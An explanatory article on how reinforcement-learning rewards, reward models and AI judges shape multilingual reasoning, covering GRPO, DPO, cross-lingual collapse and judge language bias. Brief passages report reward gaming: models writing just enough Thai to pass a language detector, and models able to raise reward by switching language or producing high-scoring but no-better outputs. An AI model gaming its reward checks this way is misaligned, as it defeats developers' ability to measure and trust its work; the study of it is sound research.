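# Rewarding English-like reasoning in multilingual language models

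## What does it mean to reward English-like reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a step-by-step solution, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRPO Beyond English* that research on this kind of training still deals mostly with English. For a question in Swahili or Thai, developers have to decide what a good trace looks like, and they commonly use English reasoning as the standard.

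Rewarding English-like reasoning can mean two things. A model may be rewarded for writing its reasoning trace in English, whatever the language of the question. Or it may reason in another language, such as Swahili, and receive a higher reward the closer the content of its trace is to that of an English solution. Both practices are called "English-centric", so they are easy to confuse, but they can have opposite effects on a model.

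### One question and three traces

Suppose a user asks, in Swahili, for the profit on 12 trays bought at 300 shillings each and sold at 350. A model might produce any of these traces.

| Trace | Language | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | English | Sales: 12 × 350 = 4,200. Cost: 12 × 300 = 3,600. Profit: 4,200 − 3,600 = 600. |
| B | Swahili | Mauzo: 12 × 350 = 4,200. Gharama: 12 × 300 = 3,600. Faida: 4,200 − 3,600 = 600. |
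| C | Swahili | Faida kwa kila trei: 350 − 300 = 50. Jumla: 50 × 12 = 600. |

Trace B is trace A in Swahili. Trace C calculates the profit on one tray and multiplies by 12, which is a little shorter and just as sound. All three reach 600. In this example, the training data contain one worked English solution to the problem, called the reference trace, which uses the same method as trace A.

### Rewards for checkable answers

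The simplest reward depends only on the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A rule compared the model's answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. A format reward of equal weight checked that the reasoning trace was between designated tags. Neither reward depended on the trace's content or language. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Parts of the traces also became hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed in a single solution.

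To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek-AI used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ outputs, and output number $i$ receives the reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each output:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards, and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. A positive advantage makes every token (word or word fragment) of that output more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead.

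GRPO scores each trace relative to the others in its group. In the tray example, if only the answer counts, traces A, B and C each get a reward of 1, whatever their language or method. The average is also 1, so no trace has an advantage. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for writing in English changes the rewards to 1.5, 1 and 1, and the advantages to +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Dobler and colleagues used the same weight for their language reward, which they gave only when the answer was correct. Training with this bonus makes traces B and C less likely, even though they are correct.

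Shrinking the bonus to 0.01 would leave the three advantages exactly the same, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes more generally that when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow. Once a group contains both right and wrong answers, the size of the bonus matters again. So a language bonus has the most effect on questions that the model already answers reliably.

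### Reward models and preference pairs

Many qualities of a text can't be checked against an answer key. For these, developers collect pairwise preferences, which are judgements that one of two outputs is better, and train a reward model to predict them. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. Under this model, the probability that a judge prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap moves the probability closer to 0 or 1.

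A general language model can also do the judging, in which case it is called an AI judge. For the later model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI had its own DeepSeek-V3 model compare pairs of responses four times each, in random order, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. The company used the resulting reward model for general helpfulness. It did not use learned scores for mathematical reasoning, because it had seen large-scale training produce outputs that scored well without being any better.

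Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a single pair it is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

and training lowers the average of $L$ over all the pairs. Here $y_w$ is the preferred output, $y_l$ is the other output for the same question, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$ when it is asked the question, and $p_0(y)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The number $\beta$ comes from an objective that penalises drift away from the frozen copy, and a larger $\beta$ means a heavier penalty.

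The ratio $\rho$ therefore measures how much more likely an output has become since training began. In this example, trace B is preferred to trace C. At the start, the two models assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training multiplies B's probability by 2.7 and divides C's by 2.7, the loss falls to about 0.60 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

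This formula does not include correctness. Whoever builds the pairs decides what "better" means, and if they rank traces by closeness to an English solution, B will always rank above C.

### Written in English, or modelled on English

The English-reasoning reward is "English-centric" in the first sense. Dobler and colleagues trained models with this reward and others with a native-language reasoning reward, a bonus for writing in the language of the question, and compared the two. A program that detects languages is enough to compute either reward, but it can distinguish only A from B, not B from C.

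Similarity rewards belong to the second sense. They compare a trace with a reference trace, usually in English, and increase as the content becomes more similar. In *MAPO*, She, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured this similarity with a translation model. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and added a separate reward for keeping to the language of the question.

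The table gives the GRPO advantages of the three traces under each kind of reward. Every trace receives a reward of 1 for its correct answer. Each language bonus is 0.5, and the similarity scores (0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.5 for C) are invented for illustration.

| Reward added to correctness | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English-reasoning reward | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
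| Native-language reasoning reward | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Similarity reward | +0.98 | +0.39 | −1.37 |
| Similarity and native-language rewards | −0.98 | +1.37 | −0.39 |

Trace A outscores trace B on similarity because it matches the English reference in wording as well as in content. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* notes that plain embedding similarity is highest when the output is identical to the reference, whatever language the user wrote in. A similarity reward can therefore end up rewarding English reasoning unless something else keeps the reasoning in the user's language.

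In the last row, trace B gets the highest reward. A model trained that way could write every trace in Swahili and still learn English-like ways of solving problems. Trace C, a correct Swahili solution by another route, is still below the group average. Only the native-language reward on its own gives B and C the same score and ranks both above A.

### What accuracy leaves out

Three measures recur in evaluations. Accuracy is the share of outputs with the correct final answer. Language consistency is the share written in the language of the question. Joint accuracy is the share that are both at once, and *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* defines it as

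$$A_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \delta[f(o_n) = l_n]\cdot\delta[\hat{a}_n = a_n]$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $f(o_n)$ the language that a detector finds in output $o_n$, $l_n$ the language of the question, $\hat{a}_n$ the model's answer and $a_n$ the right one. The symbol $\delta$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Traces A, B and C together have an accuracy of 100% and a joint accuracy of 67%.

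Joint accuracy must be counted separately because the other two figures do not determine it. If 60 of 100 outputs are correct and 50 are in Swahili, anywhere from 10 to 50 could be both.

Most of the measurements come from four sets of mathematics problems:

- MGSM, from *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), has 250 grade-school word problems, translated by hand from English into ten languages.
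- MMATH, by Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MMATH*, has 374 problems in ten languages, English included, from competitions and a harder mathematics test set.
- PolyMath, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolyMath*, has 500 problems in 18 languages, at four levels from school exercises to Olympiad and frontier mathematics.
- Translated AIME, as Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) use it in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, has 60 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, which a language model translated from English.

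MGSM is the oldest of these benchmarks and now the least informative for strong models. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) listed several such models that already scored between 87% and 89% on it. Translated AIME is much harder, but it has only 60 problems, so each one changes the score by 1.7 percentage points.

*LANG* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports MMATH results that show how much an accuracy score can hide. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

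| Language of the question | Accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Chinese | 23.8% | 21.0% |
| Thai | 21.5% | 0.5% |
| French | 24.1% | 0.2% |
| Average of ten languages | 23.8% | 6.0% |

The model is slightly more accurate on French problems than on Chinese ones, but it almost never produced a correct solution entirely in French. Luo and colleagues show a typical case from another model, which was asked in French about the coefficients of a polynomial and both reasoned and answered in English.

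The gap can vary for the same model, however. On PolyMath, Fan and colleagues found that the same Qwen model had nearly equal difficulty-weighted accuracy (13.5%) and joint accuracy (12.7%). On MGSM, with prompts that included worked examples in the question's language, *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* reported that the model's language consistency was 99.0%. After fine-tuning on a thousand worked solutions in English, language consistency fell to 31.0% and joint accuracy fell from 58.1% to 21.9%. Accuracy on the English version of the test rose from 81.2% to 87.2%, so the training would have looked successful from the English score alone. Language consistency figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark, the prompt and the model's training history.

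Studies also differ in which part of the output has to match. Fan and colleagues require both the trace and the final answer to be in the question's language. Luo and colleagues score the two separately, and for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 40% of traces and 45% of answers matched. Detectors also make mistakes; when Luo and colleagues checked 100 of their detector's labels by hand, five were wrong.

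Traces B and C are both correct and both in Swahili, so they score the same on accuracy, language consistency and joint accuracy. If a reward gradually replaced C-like solutions with B-like ones, none of these measures would change unless the model also became more or less likely to answer correctly.

### The dispute

One side holds that English is the best available source for teaching models to reason in other languages. Models are trained on far more English than Swahili and usually reason better in it, while worked solutions in Swahili are scarce and expensive to produce. Arithmetic is the same in every language, so a correct English solution should be a good guide for a Swahili one. She et al. took this view early, proposing English reasoning as the "director" for other languages.

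The case for a similarity reward is strongest where a model mostly fails. If every Swahili attempt at a problem is wrong, a correctness reward gives them all zero, and the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. Fan and colleagues describe this shortage of successful attempts as a central obstacle in languages where models are weaker. A similarity reward still distinguishes an attempt that set up the problem properly but made a mistake in the last line from one that made no sense at any point.

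However, the features of good English reasoning may not carry over to other languages, and Ki and colleagues argue that rewarding English-like reasoning can penalise sound reasoning in those languages. Trace C illustrates this concern. As a model gets better at solving Swahili problems, more of its attempts are correct, so a similarity reward increasingly ranks correct answers by how closely they resemble English reasoning.

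People often use evidence about one sense of "English-centric" to argue about the other. Wang and colleagues found that models score better when made to think in English. Dobler and colleagues found that English-reasoning rewards beat native-language rewards by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model, in languages seen during training. Those results bear on whether a model should write trace A or a trace in Swahili, but not on whether a model writing in Swahili should prefer trace B to trace C. To settle that, researchers need to know whether closeness to an English solution predicts a correct answer within each language, and whether training for closeness produces more correct answers than training for correctness alone.

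## Why do models drift into English when only correct answers are rewarded?

Models trained with a reward that checks only the final answer often stop reasoning in the language of the question and switch to English, even though the reward doesn't depend on the language used. This happens when a model's English attempts are correct more often than its attempts in the other language. A larger share of the English attempts then gets a positive advantage, so GRPO makes English more likely.

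### One group of eight answers

Suppose a model samples eight answers to a Swahili question, reasoning in English for four and in Swahili for the other four. Three of the English traces and one of the Swahili traces reach the correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the group average is 0.5. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, giving each correct answer an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The advantages add up to +1.0 for the English traces and −1.0 for the Swahili traces. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

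Suppose a group has four English traces, three of them correct, and four Swahili traces, one of them correct. The correct Swahili trace gets the same advantage as each correct English one, so the reward is not biased against Swahili itself. But the first few words of a trace largely determine the language of the rest, and in this group English openings were followed by correct answers more often. On balance, training therefore makes English openings more likely. The next group may contain five English traces, and the one after that six.

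Developers could try to stop this by paying for Swahili or by punishing English:

| Reward rule | English traces | Swahili traces | Group average | Summed English advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer earns 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Correct answer earns 0.9, every Swahili trace a further 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| Correct answer earns 1, but any English trace gets −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.375 | −2.5 |

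With the small bonus, the model still drifts towards English, only more slowly. The heavy penalty reverses the direction. A short formula covers all three cases. If a group of $G$ answers has $n_E$ English traces with average reward $\bar r_E$ and $n_S$ Swahili traces with average reward $\bar r_S$, then

$$\text{summed English advantage} = \frac{n_E\, n_S}{G}\,(\bar r_E - \bar r_S)$$

The model drifts toward whichever language has the higher average reward. In this group, English answers are correct 50 percentage points more often than Swahili answers. A correct answer adds 0.9 to the reward, so the Swahili bonus would have to exceed 0.45 to reverse the drift. A bonus of 0.1 can offset an accuracy gap of only about 11 percentage points.

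The effect of the bonus also depends on which answers receive it. Dobler and colleagues gave theirs only to correct answers because, in preliminary runs on low-resource languages, training had collapsed or the models had overfitted to the format reward. In the group above, adding 0.5 for correct Swahili answers leaves the English sum at +0.75, while adding 0.5 for every Swahili trace, right or wrong, brings it to zero.

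The fraction in front of the brackets is zero if all eight traces are in one language. A model that never writes in English therefore can't drift into it this way, and a bonus for writing in Swahili has no effect once a model has stopped using Swahili. For this reason, Dobler and colleagues used native-language rewards only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were already in the target language.

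### Cross-lingual collapse

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tracked this drift during training and named it cross-lingual collapse. Accuracy rises while the reasoning reverts to the language that dominated the model's original training data. The researchers used GRPO to train three small open models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which they had translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) had learned mostly from English text, while Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) were more multilingual. The researchers tracked the drift by measuring the share of words in each reasoning trace that were in the question's language, excluding mathematical notation.

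The drift was clearest for Llama in Ukrainian. Between roughly steps 100 and 250 of training, English almost completely replaced Ukrainian in its reasoning traces, and accuracy jumped over the same period. In one example, the model reasoned in Ukrainian at step 100 and got the problem wrong, then solved it in English at step 200.

| Model and language | Accuracy before and after | Words in the question's language, before and after |
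|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |
| Llama, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama, Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Qwen, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

The researchers conclude that the drift depends on how much text a language has: models mostly keep reasoning in Chinese and Japanese, drift somewhat in Korean, and switch to English in Thai and Ukrainian. Their own results fit this only loosely. OLMo switched to English in all five languages, while Llama kept reasoning in Thai and Qwen in Ukrainian.

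An accuracy gap alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Before training, Qwen was 39 points less accurate on Ukrainian questions than on English ones, yet it stayed in Ukrainian, while Llama switched to English with a smaller gap of 26 points. But Llama already used more English, which made up 16.0% of the words in its Ukrainian traces before training, compared with 0.7% in Qwen's. Each of the two multilingual models collapsed in only one language, the one whose traces contained the most English before training. Two cases are not many, but they are consistent with how training uses the group of eight samples, since it can favour English only if English appears in them.

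Changing how the model samples its attempts gives more direct evidence. At a lower temperature, which makes a model choose likelier words more often, Llama kept 81.2% of its words in Ukrainian without any language reward. Its accuracy reached 65.6%, compared with 70.9% in the run that collapsed.

Harder training problems increase the drift into English. Qwen's Korean traces were still 94.0% Korean after 2,000 steps on GSM8K. When the researchers mixed in harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on a Korean translation of MATH500, a more difficult test, was 46.7% instead of 27.1%. They suggest that difficult problems widen the gap between English and Korean reasoning, so the reward favors English attempts more often.

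Such gains do not show better reasoning in Korean or Chinese. The researchers gave the same problems in English and Chinese to a larger OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, that had collapsed after training on Chinese. The share of problems it solved only when they were posed in English fell from 35.8% before training to 9.9% afterwards. Of the problems it could now solve in Chinese, it also solved 95.7% in English. The model had apparently learned to apply its English reasoning to Chinese questions, which is a real improvement for a user who only needs the right number. Larger size did not prevent the collapse in OLMo, although a Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept more than 90% of its words in Chinese and Korean.

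To keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian, the researchers also tried adding 0.5 times the share of Ukrainian words to the correctness reward. The Ukrainian share stayed at 81.6%, but accuracy ended at 62.5%, 8.4 points below the run that collapsed. The model had started at 53.8%, so it kept about half of the gain from training. Discarding samples that were mostly English worked slightly better, with 63.8% accuracy and 88.0% Ukrainian words. The accuracy loss is well above the average gap that Dobler and colleagues found between English-reasoning and native-language rewards, so results from a single model and language can be a poor guide to the usual loss.

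### Mixing languages within a trace

Many models switch to English only partly. They start in the user's language, insert an English term, continue in English for a paragraph and perhaps return. Researchers call this language mixing. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studied it in 15 languages and found that models use English and Chinese as pivot languages, working in them on questions asked in a third language. Mixing increased with difficulty, for example from elementary to college mathematics. Restricting models to Latin or Chinese characters while reasoning improved accuracy, which suggests that the pivots help. However, French and Swahili also use the Latin alphabet, so the restriction did not test the effect of English alone.

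Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced language mixing to the stage of training that rewards checkable answers. They gave successive Alibaba models the MATH500 problems in Chinese. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on example answers and human preferences, mixed languages in 8.8% of problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba had also trained with rewards for checkable answers, did so in 77.4%. On the English versions of the same problems, QwQ mixed languages in only 0.6%, so almost all of its switching was from Chinese to English.

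Li and colleagues then looked at checkpoints of a much smaller model during GRPO training, this time on English problems, and compared each answer's score with its group's average, as GRPO does. At the start, 25% of the answers mixed English and Chinese. Those answers scored 0.118 above the group average, and the single-language answers scored 0.039 below it. At step 1,200 the single-language answers scored higher, so the paper's claim that mixed answers consistently did better isn't quite true, but by then only 14% of the answers were still in one language. By step 1,800, every answer was mixed.

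To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when it answered in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points on MATH500 but rose on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance examination. Without the restriction, the model switched to English on those questions even though this made it less accurate. Training on correct answers favours whichever language worked better on the training problems, and the model may carry that preference over to problems where it lowers accuracy.

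The final answer usually stays in the user's language, even when the reasoning does not. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* attributes this to training that supervises the answer but not the reasoning steps. On hard problems, the answer can also switch to another language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two small reasoning models that could think in any language but were asked to answer in a specific one. At the highest difficulty, one model gave fewer than 90% of its answers in the requested language for six of eight languages, and the other did so for seven of eight. Models without a reasoning stage stayed comparatively stable as the problems got harder.

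### How far a trace can drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask what a correctness reward permits in principle. They define language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for question $x$, $\pi$ is the model's distribution, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence becomes large when the model gives very little probability to things that people would plausibly write.

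Training on correct answers alone provably sets no upper limit on this drift. The expected reward depends only on the total probability of reaching the right answer, added up over all possible traces, so the traces can change in any way that doesn't lower that total. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example solutions, does set a limit, because straying from the example traces increases the training loss. The Korean experiment is consistent with this. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that 96.8% of Qwen's words stayed Korean when it was fine-tuned on translated solutions instead, including the harder ones. With this training, its accuracy on MATH500 was only 30.9%, against 46.7% with GRPO.

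A further theorem holds that any cap on drift also limits the best achievable reward, and that loosening the cap always raises that limit. The highest-scoring model puts all its probability on the likeliest answer, while people always leave some chance of a different one. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can therefore grow just because the model puts more probability on the likeliest answer, even if its reasoning traces don't change. So the theorem doesn't prove that keeping a model in Swahili must lower its accuracy. They also leave open how much drift a practical training run needs, and they doubt whether language mixing counts as drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too.

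### Paying for the user's language

The first widely known remedies came from two developers in 2025. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a language consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company added this number directly to the rest of the reward and accepted slightly worse performance in exchange for more readable traces. If a correct answer earns 1, a trace written entirely in Swahili also earns 1 for its language. In the group of eight, that would change the summed English advantage from +1.0 to −1.0.

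The language reward did not stop DeepSeek-R1 from mixing languages. Li and colleagues found at least one switch in 27.1% of its answers to Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without that reward. But words outside the prompt's language made up 0.38% of DeepSeek-R1's text, compared with 0.82% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI had rewarded the share of words in the prompt's language, and by that measure DeepSeek-R1 mixed less.

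The French company Mistral used a much smaller reward for its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025). In early experiments without any language constraint, outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral then translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. An output earned 0.1 for the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer and another 0.1 if a language classifier found that the problem, trace and answer were all in the same language. Mistral also instructed the model to think in the user's language.

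Mistral reports that this was enough to keep the model in the user's language with little switching, while maintaining its performance on reasoning tasks. Yet the drift continues in the second row of the table of reward rules, which uses the same weights. (The format reward makes no difference, since every well-formed answer gets it.) The two results are compatible because a bonus of 0.1 is enough when the accuracy gap is below about 11 points, and Mistral's six languages all have plenty of training text. Llama's gap of 26 points in Ukrainian would have been too wide. Mistral also measures the spread of rewards over a whole batch rather than within each group, so a small bonus isn't magnified on questions that the model always gets right.

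Later developers have kept the idea but changed the details. One training stage for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of NVIDIA models, penalizes the model if the prompt is entirely in English and the output, including the reasoning trace, contains non-English tokens. This protects English users from stray Chinese words, but it doesn't penalize an English trace for a Swahili question. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on Greek, describes a GRPO experiment that presents every problem in both Greek and English, so that a language reward doesn't make the model forget what it learned from earlier fine-tuning on such pairs. The paper cites earlier work on small models in which an accuracy-only reward drove language consistency to zero and a language reward restored it without reducing accuracy.

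A stronger language reward also increases the model's incentive to fool the detector. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes models trained with a pass-or-fail language check on the whole response and a stronger model's score for how well the reasoning aligned across languages. Their traces that were meant to be in Thai were full of English and Chinese, with just enough Thai to pass the check.

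## Do reward models and AI judges work less well outside English?

Most reward models and AI judges work less well outside English, although the best judges now come close to their English accuracy on the standard translated test. Errors by either kind of scorer matter because the scores are used to train models, as when *Think Natively* (2025) rewards a reasoning trace for aligning with an English one.

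An English bias can enter a scorer in several ways. Its preference data may be mostly English. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, note that research on reward models is skewed toward English. The underlying language model may also have been trained on too little Swahili to reliably tell a sound Swahili step from a muddled one. When developers do add Swahili preference data, they often translate pairs of English answers. The translation may silently correct the mistake that made one answer worse, and the translated data includes only solutions first written in English.

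The resulting faults differ in kind. In the tray example, suppose a fourth trace, D, is in Swahili and gets the profit wrong.

| Fault | Example | Does a ranking test within Swahili reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranking | D scores higher than C | Yes |
| Language offset | B scores 4.5 and A, the same solution in English, scores 4.0 | No |
| Preference for English-style content | B scores higher than C, although both are correct | Only if the test has pairs like B and C |

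If a scorer adds a constant $b$ to every Swahili output, the offset is hard to notice because it usually cancels out. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so $b$ disappears when both outputs are in Swahili. It also disappears in GRPO when the whole group is in Swahili, because the group average rises by $b$ too. But in a group with four English and four Swahili traces, the advantages of the English traces fall by a total of $2b$ (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). The scorer then acts like an unintended bonus for writing in Swahili if $b$ is positive, or like a reward for reasoning in English if $b$ is negative.

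### Ranking answers

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is the first multilingual benchmark for reward models. It uses Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, into 23 languages. People then checked the translations. A reward model or AI judge is right when it ranks the better answer higher, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

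General language models acting as judges scored 3% lower on average in other languages than in English. Trained reward models dropped by more than 8%, as did models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores. Some scorers also varied widely between languages. Tülu 2 13B, a DPO model, scored 73.6% in German and 57.5% in Persian, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. The ten best scorers lost an average of 2.3 points on reasoning problems and about 6 points in each of the other categories.

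Those models are now old. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) tested later ones and trained their own judges, called mR3, on 72 languages. They report results on *MM-Eval* (2024), an 18-language benchmark designed for multilingual use rather than simply translated from an English one.

| Scorer | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-14B | 79.7% | 79.5% | 77.3% |
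| Qwen3-14B | 89.3% | 88.4% | 84.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.0% | 84.8% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.5% | 89.1% | 76.4% |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 91.1% | 89.1% | 85.9% |

On M-RewardBench, the gap to English is now two points or less for all five scorers. *CroCo* (2026) also found that two newer scorers beat the original baselines. But M-RewardBench leaves out Swahili, Thai, Telugu and Bengali, where models tend to reason poorly. Nemotron and mR3 tie on M-RewardBench but are 9.5 points apart on MM-Eval, which includes Swahili, Basque and Galician and covers problems such as language mixing. A high score on translated prompts in well-resourced languages is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can handle Swahili reasoning traces.

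Tests from 2026 still find a gap. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.1, to pick the correct one of two answers to exam questions in 15 languages. The models did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two models were close to chance in some conditions. The amount of training text alone doesn't explain this order, since the models did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more. The gap was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and business. The loss in M-RewardBench was also smaller on reasoning problems, so models that score mathematical reasoning may lose less accuracy outside English than those that score general conversation.

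AI judges are less reliable in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese training text is abundant. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four judges on 419 pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 78.8% to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 90.5% to 87.8%. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed when the language changed. Some of these changes may come from altered content, because a language model produced the translations, but removing 19 suspicious items left the rate between 9.1% and 13.8%.

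### The language in which a judge reasons

Modern judges often write a reasoning trace of their own before giving a score, so they face the same choice of language as the models they evaluate. Anugraha and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- instructions and reasoning both in English;
- instructions in the language of the material being judged, but reasoning in English;
- instructions and reasoning both in the language of the material.

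To keep the comparison fair, they trained on the same examples in each case. They kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied the model judgements, had reached the right verdict under all three arrangements. They also discarded examples that a smaller model consistently solved.

The judges were most accurate when both the instructions and the reasoning were in English. Translating only the instructions made little difference for the larger judges. Reasoning in the language of the material gave the lowest accuracy but improved most with training. Trained judges reasoning in that language were more accurate than untrained judges working entirely in English. Training on traces that GPT-OSS-120B wrote directly in the target language worked better than training on translated English traces.

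The quality of the judges' reasoning showed a similar gap. For low-resource languages, GPT-5-mini gave the 14-billion-parameter mR3 judge an average of 2.86 for factual correctness when the judge reasoned in English and 2.67 when it reasoned in the language of the material. Some averages in the comparison reached 3.00. But GPT-5-mini is also an AI judge and may itself be less reliable on text in those languages.

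These results favour having the judge reason in English, but they do not mean that it should prefer English in the traces it scores. A judge can reason in English about a Swahili solution and still give it full marks.

### Different scores for the same content

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language alone affects scores by giving four AI judges and four reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models gave English the lowest scores. They tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text.

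Checking how often a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, the usual test, can miss large differences in how it scores different languages. On safety prompts, Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. But when the researchers applied the same pass mark to every language, 23% of English answers passed, compared with 67% of Ukrainian ones. The model scored one poor answer at −4.51 in English and its Ukrainian translation at +3.57. The researchers warn that a model trained on such scores could raise its reward just by changing language.

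The researchers suggest that scorers give higher scores when they are less certain. Languages whose text was harder for the underlying model to predict got higher scores on average, with a correlation of 0.81. Within a single language, though, answers to chat prompts tended to score lower when they were harder to predict. Language also still helped predict the score after the researchers controlled for this difficulty, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

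Other studies found bias in the opposite direction. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave low-resource languages lower scores. They also had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language, and measured the preference for English as

$$\text{preference} = \text{accuracy when the English answer is right} - \text{accuracy when the other answer is right}$$

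A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a preference of 20 points. Most judges favoured English answers to English questions. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured that language. Yin's four judges showed no general preference for English. When they compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they rated the two equal in 82% to 98% of cases. In the remaining cases, they chose the Chinese version more often.

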